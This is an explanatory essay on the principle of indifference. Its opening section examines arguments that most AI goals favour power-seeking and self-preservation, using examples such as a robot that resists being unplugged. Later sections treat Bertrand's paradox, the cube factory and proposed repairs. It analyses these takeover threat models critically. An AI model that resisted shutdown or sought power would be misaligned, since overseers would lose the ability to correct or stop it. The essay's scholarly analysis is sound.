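# The principle of indifference and claims about what most AI goals favour

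## What does it mean to say that most goals favour something?

The principle of indifference is the rule that possibilities should be given equal probability when nothing known favours one over another. It is the usual reason for thinking that an unexamined die has a one-in-six chance of landing on four. It is also a mostly unstated assumption behind a family of claims about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People who make these claims hold that most of the goals an AI agent could have would lead it to protect itself, gather resources or seek power, and that an agent whose goals nobody has chosen with care will therefore probably do such things. Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "most" means when applied to all possible goals, a collection with no obvious size.

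A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that a wide range of final goals give reason to pursue the same means. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro illustrates the idea with a robot that cares only about winning as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot cannot win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. Money would buy chess books and tutors, so it also has a reason to get money. Very little of this reasoning depends on chess, so it is tempting to generalise from the robot to most goals.

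### A robot with three outcomes

Suppose we model a warehouse robot's day as having three possible outcomes: the robot is off, the parcels are sorted, or the floor is clean. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is by the robot's final goals. For a robot that mainly wants sorted parcels, the numbers might be 0.2 for "off", 0.9 for "sorted" and 0.4 for "clean". The philosopher Christian Tarsney uses the same setup, with any finite number of outcomes from three upwards, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities, and grants that this is a substantive assumption about the agent.

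The robot has two buttons. One turns it off for good, and the other keeps it on and lets it choose later between sorting and cleaning. A robot with the numbers above stays on, and so does any robot whose highest number is for "sorted" or "clean". Only a robot whose highest number is for "off" presses the first button.

To work out what share of the possible goals favour staying on, one can first group the utility functions by the outcome they rate highest, leaving ties aside. This grouping is a partition, which means its cells do not overlap and together cover all the possibilities. It has three cells, and the robot stays on in two of them. However, this does not mean that two thirds of the goals favour staying on. Each utility can take any value between 0 and 1, so every cell contains infinitely many utility functions, and dividing one infinity by another gives no fraction. A share requires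 a measure, which is a rule that assigns sizes to sets of possibilities.

One natural measure treats each utility function as a point in a cube, with one axis for each outcome, and uses volume as size. By symmetry, each of the three cells fills a third of the cube, so the goals that favour staying on make up two-thirds. Somebody else could divide the same utility functions for the same robot into two cells, "off is best" and "something else is best", give each a size of one half, and conclude that goals are evenly split. Preferring volume requires a reason, even though it may well look like the better choice. Two old puzzles about even spreads of probability, Bertrand's paradox and Bas van Fraassen's cube factory, suggest that such reasons are hard to find.

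### The wordings of the thesis

The best-known statements of instrumental convergence differ in whether they count AI systems or goals, and in whether the claim covers all, almost all or most of them. In the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro wrote that "drives" will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design", and defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. In a 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro said that more space, time, matter and free energy help with "almost all goals". The 2013 essay uses the phrase "most goals".

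A claim can be true of most systems without being true of most goals. If a factory ships a thousand robots that want sorted parcels and one robot for each of ten other goals, most of the robots want sorted parcels, but that is only one of the eleven goals. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) restate Omohundro's thesis as a claim about "most highly capable" systems. The restated thesis is still about systems, but no longer about all of them.

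The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual name and its most quoted form. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom says that certain things would raise the chances of an agent's goal being realised "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A wide range need not be a majority, just as a restaurant can serve a wide range of dishes but only a tiny share of all the dishes there are. Just before the formal statement, however, Bostrom makes a stronger claim about "almost any final goal", and readers have tended to treat the two phrasings as equivalent. The formal statement also refers to a range of situations, and working out what share of situations it covers would require a separate measure. J. Dmitri Gallow, a philosopher who tests the thesis with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence*, knows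 of a natural way to spread probability over an agent's desires but not over the decisions it might face.

*Instrumental convergence*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, makes a claim about a narrower population of goals. The claim concerns "most compactly describable goals", and restricting it to short descriptions is already a decision about which goals to count. A semiformal version considers all programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long in some simple programming language that work as utility functions an agent could feasibly compute and plan with. It claims that for at least 90% of these programs, the best policy the agent can find falls in the class of interest, such as acquiring resources. The article calls the 90% arbitrary, and nobody counts the programs to test the claim, which is judged by whether the figure looks right "in an intuitive sense".

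*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the only wording of the claim that is backed by a theorem. Turner and colleagues take any reward function, which gives a number to each state of an environment, and form all the variants that result from swapping which states get which numbers. Roughly, "most" means that, whichever reward function one starts with, at least as many variants favour the first of two actions as favour the second. The warehouse robot's numbers 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. In four of the six, 0.9 goes to "sorted" or "clean", so staying on is best. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this gives every variant equal weight, although some may be more likely in practice.

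Proving this last claim would not prove Arbital's claim, which is about programs and the actual universe. Neither claim would settle what all sufficiently advanced systems do.

### What would help and what agents will pursue

The wordings also differ in what the goals are supposed to favour. Omohundro observes that more resources usually allow better outcomes and infers that a rational system will "therefore" adopt subgoals about resources. Bostrom draws the same kind of inference with the word "implying". The philosopher David Thorstad separates the two claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would make an agent's final goal more likely to be realised, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.

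Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help with many of Thorstad's goals. Yet Thorstad would not rob a bank tomorrow, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law also matter. Arguments for an AI catastrophe need an even stronger claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: agents would be likely to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

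Even an agent without scruples may not pursue something that would help it. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help almost anyone, but few people try to become one, given the time it takes and the odds of failure. An agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would do worse by stopping to hoard resources. Bostrom had considered modest goals like this and thought that many of them would still favour acquiring resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check and recheck its count, provided that this doesn't require giving up anything it cares about. The dispute is over whether that condition holds. Gallow considers the suggestion that the downsides will be small for a superintelligent agent, and replies that a downside is something the agent does not want, so anyone who assumes small downsides has already assumed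 something about its desires.

There is a way to close the gap. If a utility function covers everything the agent cares about, scruples and delays included, then one can count the utility functions for which seeking power is the best thing to do overall, and ignore the larger set for which power would merely be handy. Arbital and Turner and colleagues both count in this way. The price is that the count now has to weigh scrupulous utility functions against unscrupulous ones, and slow goals against urgent ones, so the answer leans more heavily on the measure. (Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the thesis also needs an account of what it is for an act to promote a goal, and that neither of the two leading accounts supports the alarming conclusions.)

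### Existence, proportion and prediction

"Most goals favour power" can mean three things. On the existence reading, many goals, of many different kinds, favour seeking power. On the proportion reading, a majority of goals favour it. On the prediction reading, the AI systems people build will probably seek power.

Examples are enough to support the existence reading. Bostrom's agents that calculate digits of pi, count grains of sand or make paperclips would all have some use for more matter and energy, and we can see this without knowing what share of all possible goals they represent. Calling the range of goals "wide" requires some sense of how much they differ from one another, but not a measure of that share. However, the existence reading is very easy to satisfy. Gallow proves that whenever two acts in a one-off decision have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires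 make the first act more rational than the second, and infinitely many others make the second more rational than the first. In the warehouse, infinitely many utility functions favour "off". So existence alone gives no reason to expect one button over the other. Gallow says that the result does not affect the convergence thesis, because the thesis concerns what is likely.

The proportion reading would tell us more, but it needs a measure. "All but finitely many goals" would express "most" without one, but Gallow's result rules that out wherever the two acts differ in their expected consequences. Counting items on a finite list also uses a measure, one that gives every item the same size, and the result depends on any arbitrary choices made in drawing up the list. Turner and colleagues encounter the same dependence before they define "most". Going left is certain to be optimal if all the probability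 is on a reward function that rewards only a state on the left, and certain not to be if it is all on one that rewards only a state on the right. They remark that what optimal behaviour tends to look like therefore "seems to depend on one's prior beliefs".

The share of possible goals that favour something is not the probability that an actual system will have one of those goals, so a prediction needs a further step. A manufacturer who reliably builds robots that want sorted parcels will produce robots that stay on nearly every time. Another manufacturer might build robots that like being off. The share of possible goals that favour staying on, measured by volume, is two-thirds for both manufacturers. Arbital's article describes convergence as a logical property of the space of possible agents, not a forecast of what any research lab will produce. It gives the example of someone who treasures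 a particular oak tree and will not cut it down for wood, even though most of the other utility functions this person might have had would favour cutting it down.

Many writers, however, do want to forecast what an AI will do. Bostrom gives three ways to predict a superintelligent agent's behaviour: from what its competent designers intended, from the human mind that served as its template, and from convergent reasons. The third is for someone who knows little or nothing about the agent's final goals. Writers usually get from that ignorance to a probability by applying the principle of indifference.

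John Maynard Keynes gave the principle its present name in 1921. Keynes (1978), a reprint of the relevant chapter, traces the rule to James Bernoulli, under the older title of the principle of non-sufficient reason, and explains the need for it: probabilities can have numerical values only if there is a stock of equally probable alternatives to start from. Odegard (2010), in *Ignorance and Equiprobability*, quotes the rule itself. If there is no known reason for asserting one of several alternatives rather than another, then relative to that knowledge each has an equal probability. In the shorthand of the University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 0628 Paradox*, a set of course notes, "no reason to favor" becomes "equal probability". Applied to the robot, the reasoning runs:

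1. Two-thirds of the possible goals favour staying on.
2. Nothing known favours any of these goals over any other.
3. So probability spreads evenly over the goals, and there is a two-thirds chance that the robot's own goal favours staying on.
4. The robot does what its goal favours, so it will probably stay on.

This is a counting argument, an inference from "more of the possibilities have the property" to "the property is likely". The measure determines both the share in the first step and what "evenly" means in the third. Someone equally ignorant who started from the two-cell partition would arrive at a probability of one half.

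Few authors name the principle, but it is easy to recognise in their arguments. Turner and colleagues write that "in the absence of prior information" one should expect an arbitrary reward function to reward power-seeking, under the conditions of their theorems. They immediately add that there is prior information, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Tarsney paraphrases "most final goals" as a statement about an agent with randomly generated goals, and explains that the randomness represents ignorance of what the agent wants. Gallow supposes, only for the sake of argument, that desires are "sampled randomly from the space of all possible desires", and considers it a fair worry that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the countless alternatives.

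A physical process could also supply the link. A thorough shuffle, for example, gives each card the same chance of ending up on top, whatever anyone knows. For goals, this would require knowing how AI systems come to have them, and the appeal to ignorance was meant to avoid the need for that knowledge. Without it, is a person entitled to spread probability evenly over one description of the possible goals rather than another? If not, which claims about what most goals favour still have any content?

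## Why do uniform priors contradict one another?

A uniform prior is a starting probability spread evenly over a chosen list of cases or a chosen numerical scale. People who know nothing that favours one possibility over another can still describe the possibilities in more than one way, and each description has its own uniform prior. These priors can disagree even about something as ordinary as a book.

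Suppose you know only that a book's cover is red, blue or green. You have no reason to favour any of the three colours, so the principle of indifference gives red a probability of 1/3. But you also have no reason to favour "red" over "not red", so the principle gives red a probability of 1/2 as well. Giving "not red" twice the probability of "red" because it covers two colours assumes that the colours are equal units, which is the point in question. Someone who sorts books by shade might list six greens, three blues and one red, and the principle would then give red a probability of 1/10.

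Keynes used a similar book in 1921, without limiting its colours. If the alternatives are red and not red, the principle of indifference gives red a probability of 1/2, and the same reasoning gives 1/2 to black and to blue. The philosopher of science John Norton adds these probabilities up in *Problems for Probability*. Because the cover has only one colour, the probability that it is red, black or blue should be the sum of the three, but that sum is 3/2 and no probability can exceed 1.

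### Looking for the finest list

Choosing the most finely divided list of cases does not resolve the contradiction, because the cases on a finer list are not necessarily equally probable. Suppose two coins lie on a table. If the cases are no heads, one head and two heads, each gets a probability of 1/3. Dividing "one head" according to which coin shows it gives four cases with a probability of 1/4 each. Anyone who has studied coin tossing will prefer the four-case list, but Norton points out that this preference comes from the physics of tossing. If a collector has laid out two rare coins for display, one probably shows heads and the other tails, so that visitors can see both sides. The four cases should not then get equal probabilities.

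Some finite cases also have competing lists of possibilities that are equally long. In another of Norton's examples, thirteen squares form a diamond, with rows of one, three, five, three and one, and somebody has picked a square in an unknown way. Indifference over the five rows gives each row 1/5. The top and bottom rows are single squares in the central column, so that column gets at least 2/5. Indifference over the five columns gives it 1/5. The diamond looks the same after a quarter turn, so there is no more reason to be indifferent over rows than over columns. Giving each square 1/13 avoids the clash, but it abandons indifference over both rows and columns.

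With infinitely many cases, there may be no finest list. Visible light runs from wavelengths of about 400 to 700 nanometres, and one can cut any band of colour into narrower bands without end. Whole numbers come in indivisible units, but the order in which they are listed matters. Lechalas (1903), in *Un paradoxe du calcul des probabilités*, observes that half the whole numbers up to any large stopping point are even. If the same numbers are listed in the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, with one even number after every two odd ones, the share drops to a third.

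### One chord, three answers

Uniform priors over continuous quantities can contradict one another even when nobody merges, splits or reorders the possibilities. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand collected examples in *Calcul des probabilités* (1889). One of the simplest, available in English in Futility Closet's *Bertrand's Paradox* (2017), concerns a number chosen at random between 0 and 100. A uniform prior over the number gives a probability of 1/2 that it exceeds 50. But the number exceeds 50 exactly when its square exceeds 2,500, and the square lies between 0 and 10,000, so a uniform prior over the square gives a probability of 3/4.

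Bertrand's best-known example is about chords, the straight lines that join two points on a circle. If an equilateral triangle has its corners on the circle, what is the probability that a chord drawn at random is longer than a side of the triangle? (Bertrand asked for the probability that it is shorter, as Drory notes in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015), but asking about the longer chord is now standard.) There are three arguments, each of which looks sound.

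One argument fixes an end of the chord at a corner of the triangle, which by symmetry makes no difference. The two sides meeting there and the tangent to the circle form three angles of 60 degrees. The chord is longer than a side only if it runs through the middle angle, so the probability is 1/3. One can instead fix the chord's direction and ask where it crosses the radius perpendicular to it. The chord is longer if it crosses the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2. Or one can ask where the chord's midpoint lies. The chord is longer if its midpoint is inside the concentric circle with half the radius. That circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

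All three arguments depend on d, the distance from the circle's centre to the chord. If the circle has radius 1, the chord's length is 2√(1 − d²) and the triangle's side is √3, so the chord is longer than the side exactly when d is below 1/2. The arguments give d different probability densities. A density is a curve, and the area under it between two values is the probability that d falls between them.

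If probability is spread evenly over distance, the density of d is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, and the probability that d is at most 1/2 is 1/2. If it is spread evenly over midpoints, the probability of a distance of at most d is the area of a disc of radius d divided by the area of the whole disc, or πd²/π = d². The density is the rate at which this probability grows with d, which is 2d. For the argument from a fixed end, let A be the angle between the chord and the tangent, from 0 to π/2 (the remaining directions are mirror images). Then d = cos A, and spreading probability evenly over A makes the probability of a distance of at most d equal to (2/π) arcsin d. The density is then (2/π)/√(1 − d²). Random's *Bertrand's Paradox*, an online probability lesson, lists the same three densities, and Universités de Tours et Orléans' *Le « paradoxe » de Bertrand*, notes for a French mathematics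 examination, derives them in full.

| Probability spread evenly over | Density of d | Probability that d is below 1/2 | Probability that d is below 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle at a fixed end | (2/π)/√(1 − d²) | (2/π) arcsin(1/2) = 1/3 | about 0.064 |
| Distance from the centre | 1 | 1/2 | 0.1 |
| Position of the midpoint | 2d | (1/2)² = 1/4 | 0.01 |

The gaps can be much larger than those between the three famous answers. A chord is ten times as likely to pass within a tenth of a radius of the centre when distances from the centre are uniformly distributed as when midpoints are spread evenly over the circle's area. In the simulations that accompany the French notes, chords drawn by the midpoint method are visibly sparse near the middle of the circle.

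In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, the philosopher Nicholas Shackel rules out one of the three arguments, the one from midpoints, on technical grounds. Drory explains that the centre of the circle is the midpoint of every diameter, so choosing it does not determine a chord. Drory answers this objection by asking only about chords that are not diameters. This removes a single midpoint, the centre, which has no area, and all three answers stay the same.

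Bertrand concluded that none of the answers is wrong, none is correct, and "the question is badly posed" (in Norton's translation). He thought that an instruction to choose at random is not specific enough when there are infinitely many cases. Infinity cannot be the whole explanation, since the diamond has only thirteen squares.

### The cube factory

The chord puzzle leaves out how the random choice is made, so the problem can look like a matter of wording. Van Fraassen gives a simpler example in *Indifference*, a chapter of his 1989 book *Laws and Symmetry*. A factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. What is the probability that a cube has an edge of at most 1 cm?

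Edge lengths run up to 2 cm, so the probability that a cube has an edge of at most 1 cm seems to be 1/2. But a cube has such an edge exactly when each face has an area of at most 1 square centimetre. Face areas run up to 4 square centimetres, so the same probability seems to be 1/4. The cube's volume must then also be at most 1 cubic centimetre, and volumes run up to 8 cubic centimetres, which gives 1/8.

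To see how these answers conflict, we can work out what an even spread over edge length implies about volume. Let L be the edge length, with a density of 1/2 between 0 and 2, and let V = L³ be the volume. The volume is at most v exactly when the edge is at most the cube root of v, so:

P(V ≤ v) = P(L ≤ v^(1/3)) = v^(1/3)/2

The density of V is the slope of this function:

f(v) = 1/(6v^(2/3)), for v between 0 and 8

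An even spread over volumes from 0 to 8 cubic centimetres would have a density of 1/8 throughout. Spreading probability evenly over side lengths from 0 to 2 centimetres instead gives a density over volume that is far higher for small cubes than for large ones. Half of the probability falls between 0 and 1 cubic centimetre, and only about 4% falls between 7 and 8.

The general rule behind this calculation is the change-of-variables rule. If y is a smooth function of x that always rises or always falls as x rises, then:

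density of y = density of x × |dx/dy|

The factor |dx/dy| is the rate at which x changes as y changes. For the cubes it is 1/(3v^(2/3)), and multiplying by 1/2 gives the density above. An even spread over x stays even over y only if this factor is constant, which happens when y is a fixed multiple of x, possibly plus a constant. The spread therefore stays even when centimetres are converted to inches, but not when lengths are converted to volumes. The same rule, with d = cos A, turns an even spread over angles into the first density in the table.

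The rule itself never leads to a contradiction. If someone starts with an even spread over edge lengths and uses the rule to find the probability that the volume is at most 1 cubic centimetre, they get 1/2 again. They get 1/8 only if they drop that result and apply the principle of indifference directly to volume. But the principle gives no reason to start with length rather than volume, so either choice follows it equally well.

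There are many more than three answers. Suppose we spread probability evenly over the edge length raised to any positive power k. The scale then runs from 0 to 2^k and its favourable part from 0 to 1, so the probability is 1/2^k. This is about 0.71 when k is 1/2 and less than 0.001 when k is 10. By choosing k, we can get any probability strictly between 0 and 1. Shackel expects the same of the chord problem, since there are infinitely many ways to match chords with points on a line or in a plane. Few people would measure cubes by the tenth power of their edges, but the oddness of a scale is not in itself a reason to think that probability is spread unevenly over it.

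### Reciprocals, and wine and water

Length, area and volume all rise together, but in other pairs of scales one quantity is the reciprocal of the other, so one rises as the other falls. Johannes von Kries posed an early puzzle of this type. According to Longwood University's *The Principle of Indifference*, he also seems to have been the first to state indifference as a principle in its own right, in 1886.

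In van Fraassen's version of von Kries's puzzle, a liquid has one unit of mass, so its mass density is 1 divided by its volume. A uniform prior over volume makes a volume between 1 and 2 as probable as one between 2 and 3. These volumes correspond to mass densities between 1/2 and 1, and between 1/3 and 1/2. The first density range is three times as long as the second, so a uniform prior over mass density makes it three times as probable.

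Richard von Mises's example is a mixture of wine and water. Suppose a glass holds 10 cubic centimetres of liquid, at least 1 of them wine and at least 1 water. The probability that at least half of the liquid is water depends on which quantity is given a uniform prior. The proportion of water lies between 1/10 and 9/10, and values of at least 1/2 take up half of that range, so a uniform prior over the proportion gives 1/2. The ratio of wine to water lies between 1/9 and 9, and values of at most 1 take up a tenth of that range, so a uniform prior over this ratio gives 1/10. The ratio of water to wine has the same range but has to be at least 1, so a uniform prior over it gives 9/10.

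### Dependence on the list and dependence on the scale

Uniform priors contradict one another for different reasons in the book and cube factory examples. In the book example, one list groups colours that another separates, so the probability of red depends on how finely we divide the alternatives. The two-cell and three-cell partitions of the warehouse robot's goals had the same problem. In the cube factory, each cube has exactly one edge length, face area and volume, and any one of these determines the other two, so all three scales distinguish the same cubes. The probability depends on which scale we apply the uniform prior to.

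Using finer lists of cases does not remove the contradiction. If we divide the edge lengths into eight steps of 0.25 cm and the volumes into eight steps of 1 cubic centimetre, both lists cover all the cubes. Cubes with edges of at most 1 cm take up four of the length steps but only one of the volume steps. With eight thousand equal steps on each scale, they take up four thousand and one thousand, so the answers are still 1/2 and 1/8. Settling a dispute about a list requires a reason to treat certain cases as basic, while settling one about a scale requires a reason to treat certain intervals as equal.

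Avoiding one of these problems can lead to the other. Norton considers replacing the names of colours with wavelengths, which would avoid arguments about how many greens there are. An even spread over wavelength makes the band from 400 to 500 nanometres as probable as the band from 600 to 700. But light also has a frequency, which is inversely proportional to its wavelength. In terahertz, the two bands run from 600 to 750 and from about 430 to 500, so an even spread over frequency makes the first band more than twice as probable as the second.

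Shackel explains why the principle needs a measure when the possibilities form a continuum. With a die, we can give each of the six faces the same probability and add these to get the probability of any set of faces. With a continuum of edge lengths, an even spread gives each exact length a probability of zero, and these zeros do not determine the probability of any range of lengths. Shackel therefore restates the principle for continuous cases. If we already have a measure on the possibilities, and no reason to discriminate between sets of equal measure, we should give those sets equal probabilities. We can do this by dividing each set's measure by the measure of the whole.

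On this formulation, the principle of indifference can assign probabilities only after someone has chosen a measure. For a number between 2 and 4, ordinary length is so familiar that people rarely notice they have chosen it. Shackel argues that the set of chords has no natural measure, and that each of Bertrand's arguments has to use one taken from a line or a plane. The choice of measure determines whether the answer is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, and the principle cannot justify that choice because it already assumes a measure.

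### What the contradictions prove

A person who knows only the maximum size of the factory's cubes and applies the principle of indifference without restriction must assign the same event probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The unrestricted principle is therefore inconsistent, and a person who tried to obey it in full could not have coherent probabilities.

One way to defend the principle is to say, as Bertrand did, that the question is badly posed. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bertrand paradox* reports that Henri Poincaré explained the chord puzzle this way: each of the three arguments makes a different assumption about which quantities are uniform, so they solve three different problems. Van Fraassen replies that this defence gives up the principle altogether. The principle was meant to turn an incompletely described situation into a definite probability problem, and it is no longer needed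 if we must first be told which quantity is uniform.

Whether the defence works depends on what is wrong with the question, and Shackel distinguishes two possibilities. The question may be ambiguous between several definite problems, in which case the principle survives as long as it gives each of them one answer. Or the question may be definite and still have no unique answer, in which case the principle has failed, because it was supposed to provide one. Ambiguity is a plausible diagnosis for the chord, since "at random" could refer to several ways of drawing it. It seems much less plausible for the cube factory, because "an edge of at most 1 cm" is precise and the question does not mention random choice. The question does leave out information about the factory, but the principle was meant to handle missing information.

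A prior can still be justified. Each density for the chord is consistent on its own, and a suitable physical set-up can make it correct. If someone tosses a coin onto a table with parallel lines one coin-width apart, the line that crosses the coin marks a chord, and Random gives the even spread over distance as the right model. For a needle that spins on a pivot at the edge of a disc, the right model is the even spread over angles. A dart that is equally likely to hit any two equal areas would yield the remaining density if the point it hits is taken as the chord's midpoint.

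In Buffon's needle, an eighteenth-century puzzle, an even spread has led to a successful prediction. Somebody drops a needle on a floor with parallel lines two needle-lengths apart. If the needle's angle and its distance from the nearest line are independent and evenly spread, the needle crosses a line with probability 1/π, or about 0.32. Van Fraassen reports that experiments agree very well with this figure. But if we describe the needle by how far it reaches across the floor towards the line, instead of by its angle, an even spread over that reach gives 1/4. Someone who knew nothing about how needles fall could not have told in advance which answer the experiments would support.

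Facts about production could settle the cube question in the same way. If a worker sets the edge length with a dial and uses every part of the dial equally often, the answer is 1/2. If the worker pours in a volume of molten iron that is equally likely to be anything up to 8 cubic centimetres, the answer is 1/8. In either case, knowledge of the factory, rather than ignorance, would justify the prior.

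Van Fraassen draws a stronger conclusion, that no logical grounds fix a unique probability. The contradictions alone do not establish this, because there could still be a privileged description, one where we have a reason to spread probability evenly over its cases rather than over a rival's. Lechalas thought the chord puzzle had one, because only the answer 1/2 comes from lines that cover the disc evenly. The physicist Edwin Jaynes later defended the same answer by appeal to symmetry. Norton agrees that we should treat possibilities alike when we have no reason to prefer one to another, but denies that this always means giving them equal probabilities.

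## Can the principle of indifference be repaired?

Abandoning the principle of indifference altogether would have odd results. Shackel points out that without it, you could assign different probabilities to drawing the King of Hearts and the Ace of Spades from a thoroughly shuffled pack, even though you have equal reason to expect any card. Many philosophers therefore try to keep the idea that equal reasons call for equal belief. Some restrict the principle or add a rule for choosing a description, while others stop representing ignorance by a single probability distribution.

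### Keynes's indivisible alternatives

In the 1921 chapter that gave the principle its name, Keynes also proposed a restriction on it. The principle does not apply to two alternatives if we know that either can be split into two possible, mutually incompatible alternatives of the same form. This rules out indifference between "red" and "not red", because "not red" includes "black" and "blue". It also rules out indifference between "from France" and "from the British Isles", because the British Isles can be split into Ireland and Great Britain. Keynes allows indifference over countries only if we define "country" so that no country includes two others.

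The restriction also affects what we can learn from experience. In an example that Keynes takes from von Kries, two cards from different packs lie face down, and one of them turns out to be black. If "both black", "both red" and "one of each" started out equally probable, the other card is black with probability 2/3. But "one of each" covers two arrangements, depending on which card is black. Keynes therefore treats the four arrangements as equally probable, which gives 1/2, so we learn nothing about the second card from the first. By the same reasoning, if an urn holds black and white balls in unknown proportion, the next ball is as likely to be white as black, however many black balls have been drawn.

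For the cubes, the restricted principle gives no probability, since every range of edge lengths contains shorter ranges. Keynes did not want to lose every problem of this kind, so for a point on a line he suggested cutting the line into short intervals of equal length, numbering them, and asking which numbered interval contains the point. "The third interval" does not split into two numbered intervals, so the principle applies. Keynes similarly treated a chord as the limit of a very thin area. Specifying the shape of that area then gives one answer, and Bertrand's three answers correspond to different shapes: a thin triangle, a thin strip with parallel sides, and a section of undefined shape around the midpoint.

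Numbered intervals do not solve the cube problem, however. Intervals of edge length and intervals of volume are equally indivisible in Keynes's sense, yet they still give different probabilities, 1/2 and 1/8. Keynes saw part of this difficulty. He denied that the device works for von Kries's liquid, arguing that no definite units make ranges of its volume or density equal. But that argument does not exclude the cubes, since centimetres and cubic centimetres are both definite units.

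Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, raises a more general problem. Even if something privileges one description, the paradox returns for anyone too ignorant to know what it is. Norton also gives a version of the wine and water puzzle in which nothing could privilege either description. The ratio of water to wine lies between 1/2 and 2, so the ratio of wine to water does too. Spreading probability evenly over the first ratio gives a probability of 2/3 that there is more water than wine, and spreading it evenly over the second gives 2/3 that there is more wine than water. These add up to 4/3, which is impossible because the two outcomes exclude each other. Swapping the words "water" and "wine" turns each description into the other, so any feature of one is also a feature of its rival.

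### Jaynes's indifference between problems

Jaynes (1973) argued in *The Well-Posed Problem* that the principle should be applied to problems rather than events. Our intuitions about which events are equally possible are unreliable, but we can often tell when two problems leave us in the same state of knowledge, and we should then assign the same probabilities in both. If Bertrand's problem has a definite answer, that answer cannot depend on anything the problem doesn't specify, such as the size of the circle. Jaynes expresses this with a transformation group, a set of changes, such as all rotations, that can be combined and undone. The solution must stay the same under every change in the group.

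Jaynes imagines tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor. Let the circle have radius 1, and let F(r) be the probability that a chord's midpoint lies within a distance r of the centre. The answer to Bertrand's question is then F(1/2). Jaynes works with densities, but the argument is easier to follow with F.

1. Rotation. The problem does not say which way the observer faces, so the midpoint's direction from the centre must have an even spread. This does not yet determine F.

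2. Scale. Draw a smaller circle of radius a around the same centre. Of the straws that cross it, a share F(ar)/F(a) have their midpoints within a distance ar of the centre. An observer who sees only the smaller circle faces the same problem on a smaller scale, so this share must equal F(r). Hence F(ar) = F(a)F(r), which requires F(r) = r^q for some positive number q.

3. Translation. Move the circle a distance b to one side. If a straw's midpoint was at distance r and angle θ from the old centre, its distance from the new centre is |r − b cos θ|. With F(r) = r^q, the probability of a small range of distances and angles is proportional to r^(q−1) dr dθ. Moving the circle leaves dr dθ the same but changes r. The two circles can therefore agree about the same straws only if r^(q−1) does not depend on r, which means that q = 1.

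The answer is then F(1/2) = 1/2. The scale step had already ruled out 1/3, because the F(r) that gives it, (2/π) arcsin r, is not a power of r. An even spread of midpoints passes that step, with q = 2, and fails only when the circle is moved.

Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tested the result by tossing broom straws from a standing position onto a circle five inches across. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses fitted the prediction closely. Jaynes attributed the fit to the tosser's limited skill rather than to ignorance about where the straws would land. Any rain of straws that departs from the predicted distribution must produce different distributions of chord lengths on circles in different places. A person who cannot reliably hit a particular circle certainly lacks the skill to produce such differences.

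The method can also make the probabilities for a cube's edge length, face area and volume agree. Jaynes argued elsewhere that if we are ignorant of a quantity's scale, its prior should keep the same form when we change units. The density must then be proportional to 1 divided by the quantity, which spreads probability evenly over its logarithm. If edges run from 0.5 to 2 cm, the probability that an edge is at most 1 cm is 1/2, and face areas and volumes give the same answer. But van Fraassen's cubes can be arbitrarily small. The area under the curve 1/L, where L is the edge length, is infinite near zero, so no density of this form has a total probability of 1. Norton also doubts that a change of units leaves people in the same state of knowledge. Someone who measures a time in seconds knows that the number will be 60 times as large as it would be in minutes.

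### Which symmetries?

Shackel objects that Jaynes answers a question about one physical procedure, throwing straws, when Bertrand had asked about random choice in general. Drory uses the same three symmetries to derive both of Bertrand's other answers, which shows how much the answer depends on the procedure.

To get 1/4, Drory imagines throwing darts, each with a straw that can pivot on it. If a dart lands inside the circle, the thrower turns the straw until the dart marks the midpoint of a chord. When Drory moves the circle, he keeps this midpoint in place and lets the chord change, whereas Jaynes keeps the straw's line in place and lets the midpoint change. With Drory's method, the original and moved circles agree only if equal areas have equal probabilities.

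To get 1/3, someone starts at the centre of the circle, spins a needle to choose a direction, walks to the edge, and spins the needle again to choose the direction of the chord. Only the angles matter, so changing the circle's size or position doesn't affect the distribution. Both angles are evenly spread because the person could be facing any way at each spin.

Drory also selected lines by standing a pointed stick on a randomly chosen point of the circle's edge and letting it fall, since some readers may feel that a tossed straw selects a line directly and that darts and spinners do not. The stick fell across the circle in 363 of 700 attempts, and 123 of those chords were longer than the triangle's side, a proportion of 0.339, which is close to 1/3. Experiments can confirm either answer, depending on how we toss or drop the sticks, so "unchanged when the circle moves" is a definite requirement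 only once we have said what stays in place.

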